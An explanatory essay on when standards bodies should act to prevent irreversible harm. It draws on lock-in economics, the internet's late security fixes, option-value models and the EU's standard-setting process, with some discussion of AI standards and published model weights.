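# When to Intervene in Technical Standards to Prevent Irreversible Harm

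## What technical standards are and why timing is difficult

A technical standard is a written specification or procedure that products or organisations follow because a recognised body has approved it or because most of a market has adopted it. ABC Color's *Bruselas quiere evitar que China domine el diseño de los estándares técnicos* (2026), a newspaper report on European standards policy, gives the everyday examples of the size of A4 paper and the fit between a mobile phone and its charger. Other standards specify things that few users see, such as the length of an encryption key or how a laboratory tests a brake.

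A standards body drafts and approves standards by a set procedure. ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and the IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) work worldwide, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's protocols. The EU recognises three bodies of its own. According to Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026), CEN covers most sectors, CENELEC covers electrical engineering, and ETSI covers telecommunications and information technology. All three cooperate with the member states' national standards bodies. Even when a law depends on a standard, experts rather than legislators draft its technical content. These experts come from industry, public authorities, universities, trade unions, and consumer and environmental groups.

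### How a standard gains force

A standard binds people only when something gives it force, such as the market. A de facto standard is a specification that becomes standard because most of the market uses it, without approval by a standards body. Cabral and Kretschmer's *Standards battles and public policy* gives the example of early microcomputers that ran the DOS operating system. Each purchase made the next one more attractive because more users attracted more software and technical support.

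Standards also come from contracts and procurement, since a large buyer can require every supplier to meet a specification. In the late 1950s about a dozen nuclear reactor technologies were competing, and none was clearly ahead. The US Navy adopted light-water reactors for its submarines. According to Cabral and Kretschmer, light water was so far ahead by the time a civilian market emerged that its rivals could not catch up, although the economist Robin Cowan reported in 1990 that it had a reputation as an inferior technology. Temporary public support can have the same lasting effect with a better result. The US Department of Agriculture sponsored one method of pest control for a limited period, farmers kept using it afterwards, and a later study judged it the best outcome available.

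The law can also refer to a standard. EU product laws state their safety requirements in general terms and leave the detail to harmonised standards, European standards written at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an din costurile*, a Romanian news report, explains this with a toy. The law can require that a toy be safe without listing every test the manufacturer must run, and the standard supplies the tests. It might specify how hard to pull on a teddy bear's eye to check that the eye is secure. Once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard, the authorities presume that a toy that follows it meets the matching legal requirement (a "presumption of conformity"). A manufacturer may use another method, but must then prove that the method satisfies the law.

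That burden of proof gives a nominally voluntary standard much of the force of a rule, especially for small firms that cannot afford to develop their own test methods. Gândul also reports that European courts have ruled that standards cited in EU legislation are part of EU law. About 3,650 of some 27,000 European standards are harmonised.

Writing these standards takes six years on average, so companies can come under a legal duty before anyone has published the technical detail that would help them fulfil it. On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting the average to four years. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, the Commission wants clearer deadlines, some legal use of interim drafts, and a clarified role for "common specifications", a fallback for when full standards are not ready. CEN and CENELEC, in a position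 printed in Area C's *Europa, necessario sistema di normazione solido e non frammentato*, accept the aim of working faster but warn that parallel routes would fragment a system that rests on independence and consensus. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to examine the proposal. Even if they pass it unchanged, four years is a long time for a fast-moving technology, and anyone who wants to influence a standard has to start well before its effects are visible.

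### Interoperability, measurement and safety

How early to start depends partly on what the standard is for. There is a respectable case for patience with interoperability standards, which let products work together. In a simple model by Cabral and Kretschmer, two standards compete and one new customer arrives in each period. The customer weighs a personal preference for one standard, worth one unit, against the benefit of joining other users, each of whom adds a small amount *w*. Once one standard leads by more than 1/*w* users, every later customer chooses it, even those who prefer the other. If each user adds a hundredth of a unit, this happens when the lead passes a hundred users.

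Suppose an official can intervene once and knows that one standard suits more people than the other, but not which. The official learns a little from each purchase. An official who cares only about future users should wait until the last moment before one standard's lead becomes decisive, then support the trailing standard enough to halve the gap. If the leading standard is better, it will probably win anyway. An official who cares only about present users should back a clear leader at once.

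The paper calls these results tentative, and its main example offers mixed evidence. For second-generation mobile phones, the European Commission mandated a standard very early, while the US regulator left the choice to the market. Europeans adopted mobile phones faster and could roam more easily between networks, but those advantages faded as the technology matured. The competing third-generation standards both used CDMA, the technology that had survived competition in the United States.

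A measurement standard specifies how to test or describe something so that different laboratories get comparable results. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) describes a European Commission specification for medical tests that diagnose conditions such as HIV. It sets how many experiments to run, whether laypeople or experts should administer the test, which metrics to record and what thresholds the test must exceed. Writing it required knowing what a good diagnostic test does. Standards for electrical goods similarly rely on well-understood quantities such as voltage and current. Pouget and Zuhdi found that AI standards lacked such a basis in 2024 and remained more subjective.

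The sensible time to set a measurement standard is therefore after a reliable method exists but before a law or safety standard fixes a limit in its units. If the measure is flawed, the limit will be too, and correcting the measure later will mean reconsidering the limit.

Safety standards are the hardest to time. In Cabral and Kretschmer's model, a patient official loses nothing by waiting, because nobody is injured while the official gathers information, but a dangerous product may injure people in that time. The usual order of safety work also favours an early start. Pouget and Zuhdi describe how established sectors first make a product safe by design, then add guards, and finally give users instructions and warnings. A standard that appears after the designs are settled can still require a guard or a label, but changing the design will cost far more.

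An early safety standard has to be written with incomplete knowledge. IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, sets four safety levels according to the risk a failure would pose and prescribes measures for each. Its software part, from 2010, recommends against using AI in safety-critical systems, because engineers cannot verify an AI system piece by piece as they can ordinary software. This is a cautious default that a committee can relax later. ISO and IEC have since announced work on a separate technical specification for AI in safety functions.

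### Collingridge's dilemma and his answer to it

David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology studies, gave the best-known account of the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025, *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*). He also argued that by the time the need is clear, change has become expensive and slow.

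*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Today anyone can see the effects, but changing the car means changing much else that has grown up around it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes this late-stage difficulty to the groups that form around a technology and want it to continue.

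Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that writers cite Collingridge's dilemma far more often than they engage with his arguments about it. He thought better forecasting would not solve the problem, because people decide about new technologies in ignorance and will make mistakes. He advised choosing technologies and decisions that are easy to correct, a property he called corrigibility. A decision is highly corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does only minor harm that they can undo quickly and cheaply.

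Several practical rules follow from this. One is to keep more than one technical option available, and another is to prefer systems whose performance suffers little from a wrong choice. Where nobody can tell in advance what a remedy would cost, options with low fixed costs are preferable because less money is lost if the choice proves wrong. Projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and specialised infrastructure call for caution because they make mistakes slow and costly to correct. A six-year standards process has a long lead time, which is a warning sign however good the final text is.

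Croy objects that corrigibility costs money and that Collingridge gives no way to decide how much to spend on it. If nobody in 1908 could foresee the effect of cars on the air, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. Some mistakes will be trivial, and some problems are urgent enough to justify a less flexible course. Croy quotes and rejects Collingridge's partial reply that one can judge a system's flexibility by examining the system itself, without knowing what will happen to it. This reply partly works for standards, because an engineer can see from a draft whether products could later switch to a different value or whether the value will be built into hardware. But Croy is right that this does not establish how much the flexibility is worth, which requires some forecast of the likely harm. He ends with a more modest rule, that developers should include some corrigible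 options among those they pursue.

de Jong (2025), in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, adds that flexible design needs foresight too, and that in practice it often shrinks to periodic evaluation. Her example is quantum computing, whose core capabilities could undermine present security protocols. Adaptable design alone, she argues, cannot fully remove that risk.

### Reversing the harm and reversing the standard

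Part of the trouble is that "easy to correct" can mean either that people can undo the harm a bad standard causes or that they can replace the standard itself, both in the document and in the products that follow it. Harm is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would involve a cost or delay that nobody would accept in practice. Collingridge's terms allow for this distinction, since he called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its "control cost" and counted the cost of the error separately.

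How hard a standard is to change does not determine whether the harm it causes is permanent. Changing the size of office paper would mean replacing or adjusting printers, folders and filing cabinets all over the world, so the standard is close to irreversible, but a slightly long sheet causes no lasting harm. Genus and Stirling describe how findings by the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s led to a mistaken threshold for safe exposure. Officials can replace such a threshold once they accept the evidence, but the new one does not help people already exposed under the old one. Stricter drug laws also cannot undo earlier injuries. Eguiluz and colleagues cite thalidomide, which left more than 10,000 babies with severe physical abnormalities before the United States made clinical trials more rigorous.

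Encryption can combine both difficulties, because a weak method may be built into a great many devices and a secret that someone has read cannot become secret again. In such cases, planning to revise the standard later is a poor substitute for getting it right, though better than having no plan. Where the harm is mild or easy to repair, an awkward standard mostly just costs money, and the argument for waiting to learn more is stronger.

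Someone considering a particular draft standard faces several decisions, in rough order. The first is how reversible the harm would be, because that determines how serious a mistake would be. This judgement has to account for lock-in, where users keep a standard because switching costs too much. The next is whether to act now or wait, which depends partly on option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Acting achieves little once the committee can no longer change its text, so the stages of the procedure and access to the drafters both matter. The standards for the EU's AI Act are the main current example. Meanwhile, companies may settle the matter themselves by adopting a protocol that no standards body has approved. If the standard is to contain a safety parameter, a number or fixed rule that separates permitted from forbidden behaviour, someone has to choose its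 value before deployment and write it so that others can revise it.

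## Judging whether a harm could be undone later

Every choice is irreversible in some respect, because nobody gets time back. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) gives the example of someone who spends an afternoon playing tennis instead of working. Similarly, a government can tear up a highway but cannot recover the months in which the land was a road. A rule against irreversible acts would forbid everything if it counted lost time.

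Sunstein suggests thinking of irreversibility as a continuum. People can often restore damaged land or a felled forest, though the cost varies. He also ties irreversibility to seriousness, since losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but nobody takes special precautions against it. Similarly, a plaintiff who asks an American court for an injunction before trial has to show that irreparable harm is likely, and the harm must also be serious.

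Someone reading a draft standard can judge how reversible a harm would be by asking whether anyone could restore the earlier state, what that would cost, how long it would take, counting the harm that continues in the meantime, and who would have to do it. The last question is easy to overlook. A harm is far easier to undo when one company can send a fix to every device overnight than when thousands of independent organisations must all act, even if the total cost is the same.

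### Deaths, destroyed property and disclosed information

Nobody can reverse a death, so there is no need to ask what restoration would cost, how long it would take or who would be responsible for it. The remaining task is to estimate how many people will die before a correction takes effect. Sunstein uses the example of an imaginary pollutant that kills 200 people a year. If a standard permitted it and the revision took six years, the European average, 1,200 people would die before the corrected text was published, and more would die while old products stayed in use.

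Physical destruction varies widely in how reversible it is. An owner can rebuild a warehouse in a year or so, a forest may need decades to regrow, and nobody can recreate a forest that is millions of years old. Sunstein argues that some losses also differ in kind from a loss of money. A species is not infinitely valuable, but people don't value it the way they value money, and a payment does not replace it. A low repair bill is therefore reassuring only if the repaired thing would do what the original did.

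Disclosed information cannot become secret again, but its owner can sometimes make it useless. A bank can cancel a stolen card number within minutes, but nobody can replace a medical history or a fingerprint. One data breach can expose all three, so when judging a standard for storing data, it helps to ask which of the secrets their owners could replace.

Published model weights are an extreme case. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how an AI model behaves. A company that keeps them on its own servers can retrain the model, withdraw it or block a user. Once the company offers them for download, it cannot recall the copies, contact everyone who has one or make anyone install a safer version. Other people can also retrain the model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in early 2023, and within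 weeks copies were circulating on file-sharing networks.

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, but the harm depends on what the weights let people do that they could not do before. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends judging AI models by this "marginal risk", the risk they add to what society already accepts from technologies such as search engines. On that reasoning, a model much like ten others already available for download adds little risk. The first public release of a new dangerous capability deserves far more scrutiny, because it cannot be undone.

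### How an installed base becomes expensive to replace

People can usually, in principle, replace harmful products that are already in use, but the difficulty is the cost, which keeps rising. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, by the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), uses a model to explain why. As in Cabral and Kretschmer's model, users arrive one at a time, here in random order, and choose between two technologies, A and B. Each user picks whichever is worth more at that moment and keeps it.

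Suppose half the users lean towards A and half towards B. An A-leaning user values A at 10 + *n*<sub>A</sub> and B at 8 + *n*<sub>B</sub>, where *n* is the number of people who have already adopted each. A B-leaning user values A at 8 + *n*<sub>A</sub> and B at 10 + *n*<sub>B</sub>. At first everyone takes their favourite, but once A leads by more than two adopters, B-leaning users prefer A as well.

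If the first five arrivals are an A-leaning user, a B-leaning user and then three more A-leaning users, A has four users and B has one. For the next B-leaning user, A is worth 12 and B only 11, so that user picks A. That choice widens the gap, so nobody picks B again.

Before this point, the lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, like a tally of coin tosses. One side takes nine arrivals on average to get three ahead, and each side is equally likely to do so. In *Path Dependence*, the economic historian Puffert describes a version where each user adds only a tenth as much value. The lead then has to exceed 20, which takes 441 arrivals on average. The market therefore stays open to correction for longer when users gain less from one another.

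Reversal is cheap at first but soon becomes prohibitively expensive. When A leads by three, a subsidy of slightly more than one unit persuades a B-leaning user to choose B. When A leads by 100, the same user needs more than 98 units and an A-leaning user needs more than 102. Arthur concludes that small subsidies achieve nothing after lock-in, but that subsidies large enough to work may drive out the dominant technology.

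The model's stark result depends on assuming that nobody owns either technology or can set its price, that users look only at past adoptions, and that the benefit of extra users never levels off. If the benefit does level off, both technologies can survive. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, found that rational expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse, because people adopt the technology they expect to win.

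Lock-in does no obvious damage in the first example, because neither technology is better for everyone. It does in another of Arthur's examples. All users value A at 10 and B at 4 at first, but A gains 1 in value for every ten people who adopt it, and B gains 3. With 30 adopters each, both would be worth 13. With 90 each, B would be worth 31 and A only 19. Yet each newcomer sensibly chooses A, because B is worth only 4 while it has no adopters, so nobody ever adopts B.

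### The dispute over QWERTY

The best-known real example is the QWERTY keyboard. According to Puffert, the economist Paul David argued in the mid-1980s that its designers had arranged the keys partly to stop an early typewriter from jamming. That machine soon disappeared, but by then typing schools and manuals were teaching touch-typing for QWERTY. Offices therefore bought QWERTY machines, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. The Dvorak keyboard of the 1930s never gained more than a small following, even though experiments seemed to show it was much faster.

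In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. As Puffert recounts, they judged the experiments behind the most dramatic claims for Dvorak to be dubious and cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at two to six per cent at most. The ergonomist Donald Norman has estimated about ten per cent, but even that would probably not repay the cost of retraining typists. David's account of how QWERTY won has held up better, partly because Liebowitz and Margolis did not answer his argument about independent typing schools.

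Their wider objection is that harmful lock-in should be rare when people can foresee it. In Arthur's example, a firm that owned B could sell it below cost to the first users and earn the money back later. If nobody does this, either the better outcome was unforeseeable or the remedy would cost more than it is worth, and neither case counts as a missed opportunity for a worthwhile improvement. Puffert replies that poor foresight is normal for new technologies, so a bad outcome can be unavoidable at the time and still expensive afterwards.

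Liebowitz and Margolis's objection is somewhat weaker for safety standards. It relies on somebody profiting from the better technology, and an open standard often has no owner who could charge for it later. The people an unsafe standard injures may not be customers either. A pedestrian, for example, cannot reward a manufacturer for choosing a safer brake. But Liebowitz and Margolis are right to demand proof that the alternative would have been better after counting switching costs, and people who warn about lock-in often don't provide it.

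### When institutions and habits stand in the way

Britain's small coal wagons are a stronger case of harmful lock-in than any keyboard layout. The wagons made sense in the mid-nineteenth century, but by the early twentieth they were slow and costly to run. Puffert reports Scott's calculation that modern wagons under railway control would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent and given society a return of about 24 per cent on the investment. The historian Van Vleck defended the small wagons as suited to small deliveries, but Scott found that few coal users benefited from such deliveries.

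Engineers knew how to build bigger wagons, but the railways kept the small ones until after the Second World War. Collieries and other firms owned many of them, and regulation obliged the railways either to carry even the most antiquated wagon at a set rate or to pay heavy compensation. No railway would save much until most of the old wagons had gone. The state removed this obstacle when it nationalised both the railways and the mines, and the old wagons were soon replaced.

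Track gauges also show how much reversing a standard depends on who can act. North America had six widely used gauges in the 1870s, and once long-distance traffic grew, large railway systems and cooperating companies settled on one fairly quickly. Spain still has its own gauge, and an estimated conversion cost of 5 billion dollars has deterred it from changing. The physical task of moving rails and altering wheels was similar in both places, so an assessment that considers only the engineering will miss most of what determines whether a standard can be reversed.

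Habits and social institutions are harder to assess because the earlier state may be impossible to define. A typist can learn a new keyboard in weeks or months, but an occupation that has shrunk after automation may have lost its training schools, its employers and the towns that depended on it. Nobody would be responsible for rebuilding them even if the technology vanished.

### A proposed legal threshold

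In *Beyond Remediation*, a preprint on AI governance, Duseja (2026) proposes a legal test called the "Systemic Irreversibility Baseline", meant to identify when correcting harm afterwards is no longer enough. Three conditions must all hold: nobody can restore the affected system to working as it did before, the harm has damaged trust, credibility or standing across many decisions, and it spreads faster than a central authority can contain it.

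Duseja considers synthetic misinformation, AI-generated defamation and job losses from automation, and assigns them different legal responses. Ordinary remedies cover repairable product harms, and strict liability, under which the injured person need not prove fault, covers local irreversible ones. Systemic irreversible product harms call for design precautions, such as traceable human oversight and records of where content came from. Duseja leaves job losses to economic policy, since the software is doing what its makers intended. Separating these remedies is useful because a retraining scheme, for example, will not help someone whom a chatbot has falsely accused of a crime.

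The proposal's central definition is much less settled. Duseja calls a harm effectively irreversible if restoration to "functional equivalence" is not feasible within "governance-relevant time horizons", but does not specify a number of years. A damaged reputation might recover in ten years, which is a short time for an institution but most of a career for the person concerned. Duseja also does not specify who decides whether the restored state is equivalent. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, notes that outsiders may never know whether a remedy was enough, and the victim and the regulator may well disagree.

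Under the speed condition, whether a harm spreads faster than a central authority can respond depends on how good the authority is, so the same false story could cross the baseline in a country with a weak regulator but not in one with a strong regulator. Duseja offers a scoring rubric to make evaluators more consistent, but consistent scoring does not settle how probable a harm must be before precautions become compulsory. A standards committee has to decide that before any harm has occurred.

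Sunstein describes how the US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to discuss any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a project would involve, and how courts insist that they do so while the decision is still open. An agency can write that discussion without an exact boundary between reversible and irreversible. A standards body could adopt the same duty now by requiring drafters to answer the four questions in writing, and leave the harder legal threshold for later.

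### The internet's missing protections

The early internet's protocols, many still in use, are a long record of what happens when standards leave protection for later. Their designers were connecting a small community whose members mostly trusted one another, and three of the most important protocols accepted claims without checking them.

Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which dates from 1989, to exchange information about which internet addresses they can reach. The original protocol gave a network no way to verify that another was entitled to the addresses it announced. In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan, but its false route spread abroad and cut off much of the world from the site for about two hours. In 2012 the IETF published the framework for a system of signed records that state who may announce which addresses. By 2024 these records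 covered about half of the routes on IPv4, the older and still dominant version of the internet's address system. A further protection, published in 2017, signs every step of a route but has hardly any users.

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Its 1983 design gave computers no reliable way to tell a genuine answer from a forged one. The IETF published a first set of security extensions in 1997 and a workable revision in 2005, and the operators of the system's root digitally signed the root in 2010. By the mid-2020s, owners had still signed only a few per cent of names ending in .com.

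Email had problems with both privacy and identity. The 1982 protocol sent messages in readable form and let a sender put any address in the "from" line. A standard way to encrypt mail between servers arrived in 1999, and methods for checking the sender's domain followed in 2006, 2007 and 2015. Adoption has gone further in this case, largely because a few companies handle so much of the world's mail. In 2024 Google and Yahoo began to require bulk senders to use the sender checks, which gave those who wanted to reach their users a strong reason to comply.

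The first standardised fix for each protocol's main weakness came 14 to 24 years after the original protocol, and getting the fix adopted was often harder than publishing it. A network gains little from signing its routes until other networks check signatures, and little from checking until others sign. The coal wagons posed the same problem, but nobody can nationalise the world's networks. Adoption was faster in email once a few large providers could force it.

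Some of the harm was easy to reverse even while the protocol stayed the same. YouTube was back online within hours, but a message can't be made private again once a stranger has read it, and money sent to a forged address may never be recovered. Delaying a routing fix mostly prolongs a series of outages, while delaying a privacy fix adds permanent losses every year. Privacy protection therefore had the stronger case for being added early, although the protocols left out both.

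### What California's advisers inferred

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill and asked a group of academics to advise him on governing advanced AI. Bommasani and colleagues wrote the resulting report, which uses the internet as one of its three main historical cases. They infer that early design choices last, that the chance to influence them passes, and that AI policy should build in safety while that chance remains.

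Bommasani and colleagues cite a 1976 article that counted 339 computer crimes in 1974, with an average loss of 544,000 dollars, and described how hard it was to secure existing systems. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program intended to count the machines on the internet. The program, known as the Morris worm, copied itself out of control and infected between 5 and 10 per cent of those machines within a day. A court convicted Morris, but according to Bommasani and colleagues the security weaknesses remained and became locked in as the internet passed from a defence research agency to commercial operators.

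The worm is a poor example of that last point. It exploited easily guessed passwords and faults in particular programs, including a mail server and a user lookup service. Administrators closed those holes within days, without changing the internet's protocols. Similar programming errors persisted for decades, but more because of poor software practice than because a standard couldn't be changed. BGP and DNS would have supported the argument much better, but the report mentions neither in its account of the case.

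The paper's estimate of the damage is also hard to use. It puts the annual cost to the United States of the missed opportunity at millions of dollars, then gives consumer losses of 0.9 to 4.1 per cent of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions. Neither figure separates the effect of early protocol design from the effects of careless users, bad software or ordinary online fraud. Measuring the cost of the delay would require comparing the actual internet with one that had stronger security from the start.

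Users might have rejected a more secure internet in favor of a simpler rival. Computers in the 1980s were slow, and strong cryptography was subject to patents and US export controls. Like technology B in Arthur's second example, a secure network could have had a low value at first and a higher one later. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that the early decisions made the internet's enormous benefits possible, but they do not work out how much of those benefits an early security requirement would have put at risk.

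Their inference holds in a narrower form. While the internet was a government project, one sponsor could have paid for security and required everyone to use it, which is the remedy Liebowitz and Margolis expect a technology's owner to supply. After commercialisation, no single body had that power. People were still able to add signed routes and sender checks, and to encrypt most web traffic, without replacing the underlying routing system. But these later fixes needed far more cooperation, and some still lack it.

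How well the lesson carries over to AI depends on who keeps control after release. The report notes that AI developers can test systems in isolation and have more control over deployment than the internet's designers had. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every user at once, so an early mistake is easier to correct than one in BGP. A communication protocol that thousands of firms build into their AI agents is much more like BGP. Mistakes in published weights are harder to correct than in either case, because even if all those firms agreed, they could not recall the copies.

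## Deciding whether to act now or wait

When a harm would be hard to undo, a standards committee could reasonably see caution as either keeping a doubtful product off the market or holding off on writing a rule until more is known. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, mostly in relation to forests and pollution. Their results apply fairly well to standards, provided one keeps track of which step is irreversible.

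### The value of keeping a choice open

The idea of option value comes from two 1974 papers. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* is about the development of natural land, and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* is about a ring road around Paris that might destroy public forests. A government can put off the road for ten years and still build it, but it cannot get back a forest it has destroyed.

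Fisher (1997) reduces the argument to two periods in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. A landowner decides now whether to develop a piece of land. At the start of the second period, the owner learns what the land is worth developed and what it is worth untouched, and can still develop it if it is untouched. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developing now brings a gain of 1 in the first period. In the second period, developed land is worth 10, while untouched land is equally likely to be worth 4 or 14.

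An owner who works with averages values the untouched land at 9. That is less than 10, so the owner expects to develop it eventually anyway. Developing now gives 11 and waiting gives only 10. But an owner who waits will find out which value is right. If the untouched land proves to be worth 14, the owner keeps it. If it proves to be worth 4, the owner develops it and gets 10. The average of 14 and 10 is 12, so waiting beats developing now after all. The option value is 2, the amount by which the chance to learn raises the value of waiting. In symbols, it is

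E[max(*U*, *D*)] − max(E[*U*], E[*D*])

where *U* and *D* are the later values of untouched and developed land, and E means the average over the possible outcomes. It can never be negative, because an owner who learns something is free to ignore it. Henry proved what follows for planners: those who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they have no particular dislike of risk.

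The OECD uses the older name "quasi-option value" for the same thing, the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Fisher explains that delay has value only if the decision maker expects to learn something, and that the information has value only if the decision is still open when it arrives. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. That assumption often fails for technical standards, because engineers find many of a design's faults by watching people use it. A committee that keeps a new design off the market may know little more about it five years later. A small trial can help if any failures would also be small.

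In the forest papers, "waiting" means leaving the trees alone, but in arguments about technology it usually means letting products go on sale while a committee gathers evidence. That is closer to building the road and seeing how things turn out. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning therefore supports a requirement that holds back an irreversible release, but it doesn't support delaying the requirement itself.

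### Compliance costs are sunk too

There is also an argument for waiting, because rules can commit people to things they cannot undo. A manufacturer that redesigns a factory to meet a standard cannot get the money back if the standard turns out to be unnecessary. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) describes this tension in climate policy. Uncertainty about the climate is a reason to emit less today, in case the damage is permanent, but also a reason to invest less in pollution control, in case the equipment proves useless.

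*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) illustrates the tension between acting now and waiting with a numerical example. A pollutant builds up in the environment, and about 2 per cent of it disappears each year. A policy that ends all further emissions costs 2 billion dollars, none of which can be recovered. Each ton now does 20 dollars of damage a year. In ten years, that figure will change to either 10 or 30 dollars, with equal probability, and stay there. An ordinary cost-benefit calculation values the avoided damage at 2.5 billion dollars, half a billion more than the policy costs, so it seems right to act now.

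But this calculation compares acting now with never acting. The government could also wait ten years and adopt the policy only if the damage figure rises to 30. In present values, waiting reduces expected policy costs by 1.330 billion dollars, because the government pays later or not at all, but increases expected damage by 1.243 billion. Waiting is therefore better by 87 million dollars. If only 1 per cent of the pollutant disappears each year, the expected damage from waiting rises to 1.492 billion and acting now is better.

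Suppose the future damage figure in Pindyck's example will be either 0 or 40 dollars, still with an average of 20. Counterintuitively, waiting becomes more attractive even though the worst outcome is now worse. A government will adopt the policy in any case if the figure turns out to be 40, but one that acted early will have wasted its money if the figure is 0.

The result depends on late action still being useful. In Pindyck's model, a government that acts in year ten stops all later emissions, the pollution from the decade of delay slowly fades, and nothing collapses in the meantime. If a hazard could do most of its damage before anyone responded, the bad news would come too late to act on, and the possible size of the loss would matter again.

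Acting early looks better if the government can recover part of the cost by reversing the policy. If it can recover 90 per cent, acting now is better by 98 million dollars, and the break-even point is about three-quarters. Acting early also looks better if the first steps are cheap. In a version where each further cut in emissions costs more than the last, waiting is better if the first ton costs 4,000 dollars to eliminate, but acting now is better if it costs 1,000. A standards committee can often divide a requirement this way, asking for inexpensive record-keeping now and leaving a costly redesign until there is more evidence.

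Whether sunk costs or irreversible damage has the stronger effect depends on the case. According to Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, the effect of sunk costs is often larger, though he also examines tipping points, where damage becomes permanent all at once. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the argument for preserving options holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails if people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. Irreversibility alone therefore doesn't settle whether to act, and a committee needs at least rough estimates of both effects.

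### A worked example

Suppose a committee is drafting a standard for a new device, and one member proposes an extra safety requirement. Complying would cost industry €10 million (all figures here are invented). Without the requirement, the design has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous design would cause a loss of €200 million. If the committee waits and the danger comes to light, a late correction costs €30 million, and by then a share *r* of the loss is beyond repair.

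Acting now results in a loss of 10 whether the design is safe or dangerous. Waiting results in no loss if the design is safe and a loss of 200*r* + 30 if it is dangerous, where *r* is the share of the harm that cannot be repaired. Since the chance that the design is dangerous is 0.1, the average loss from waiting is 0.1 × (200*r* + 30). If four-fifths of the harm is beyond repair, this average is 19 and the committee should act now. If one-fifth is beyond repair, the average is 7 and the committee should wait. The two options have the same average loss when *r* is 0.35.

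Now suppose firms can stop complying once the evidence shows the requirement is needless, and that stopping saves half its cost. The requirement is needless nine times out of ten, so acting costs 10 − 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 on average. Acting is then cheaper than waiting at both values of *r*.

These results assume that the requirement always works, somebody always notices a dangerous design, and the committee always corrects it. The table shows the results when some of these assumptions change, one at a time.

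| What changes | Acting, *r* = 0.8 | Waiting, *r* = 0.8 | Acting, *r* = 0.2 | Waiting, *r* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 19 | 10 | 7 |
| Firms save half the cost if the requirement proves needless | 5.5 | 19 | 5.5 | 7 |
| The requirement works only half the time | 19.5 | 19 | 13.5 | 7 |
| Half the time, nobody notices the danger | 10 | 19.5 | 10 | 13.5 |

If the requirement works only half the time, waiting becomes slightly better than acting, even when most of the loss is beyond repair. This is a serious objection to early safety rules, since a committee that does not yet understand a danger may well choose the wrong remedy. But waiting depends on good monitoring. If a dangerous design goes unnoticed half the time, acting becomes better than waiting, even when most of the loss would have been repairable. A committee that decides to wait should therefore be able to say who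 is looking for the harm and how they would recognise it.

The timing of the costs can change which option is cheaper when the figures are close. If the evidence takes ten years to arrive and the committee discounts later costs by 4 per cent a year, waiting with *r* at 0.2 costs about 4.7 instead of 7. Discounting also reduces the saving from dropping a needless requirement, so acting costs about 7.0 instead of 5.5, and waiting is again cheaper. With *r* at 0.8, acting remains cheaper.

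A real committee would find the probability of 0.1 the hardest number to estimate. It can instead work out how likely the danger must be for acting now to be the better choice. If dropping the requirement saves nothing, that threshold is about 5 per cent when *r* is 0.8 and about 14 per cent when *r* is 0.2. Members who cannot agree on an exact probability may still agree that it is above 5 per cent. The calculation also treats a loss of 200 as ten times as bad as a loss of 20. If the larger loss would bankrupt a whole industry or kill many people, the committee should give it more weight than that.

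### Counting back from the hazard

The value of *r* depends partly on how quickly a correction would take effect. If the loss builds up evenly over the ten years after someone discovers the danger, *r* is 0.8 when a correction takes eight years and 0.2 when it takes two. Whether waiting is acceptable can therefore depend on the lead time from the decision to write a standard until the products in use follow it.

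The mathematician Michele Mosca devised a simple test of this kind for quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that protects most internet traffic. Nobody has built one, but an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once one is built. Mosca added the years the data must stay secret to the years it would take to move to new encryption. If the total is greater than the number of years until the machine is built, some of the data will be exposed.

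If nobody has yet written the new standard, the time needed to write it comes on top. The generalised rule is that a committee has started too late if

writing time + migration time + years of secrecy > years until the hazard.

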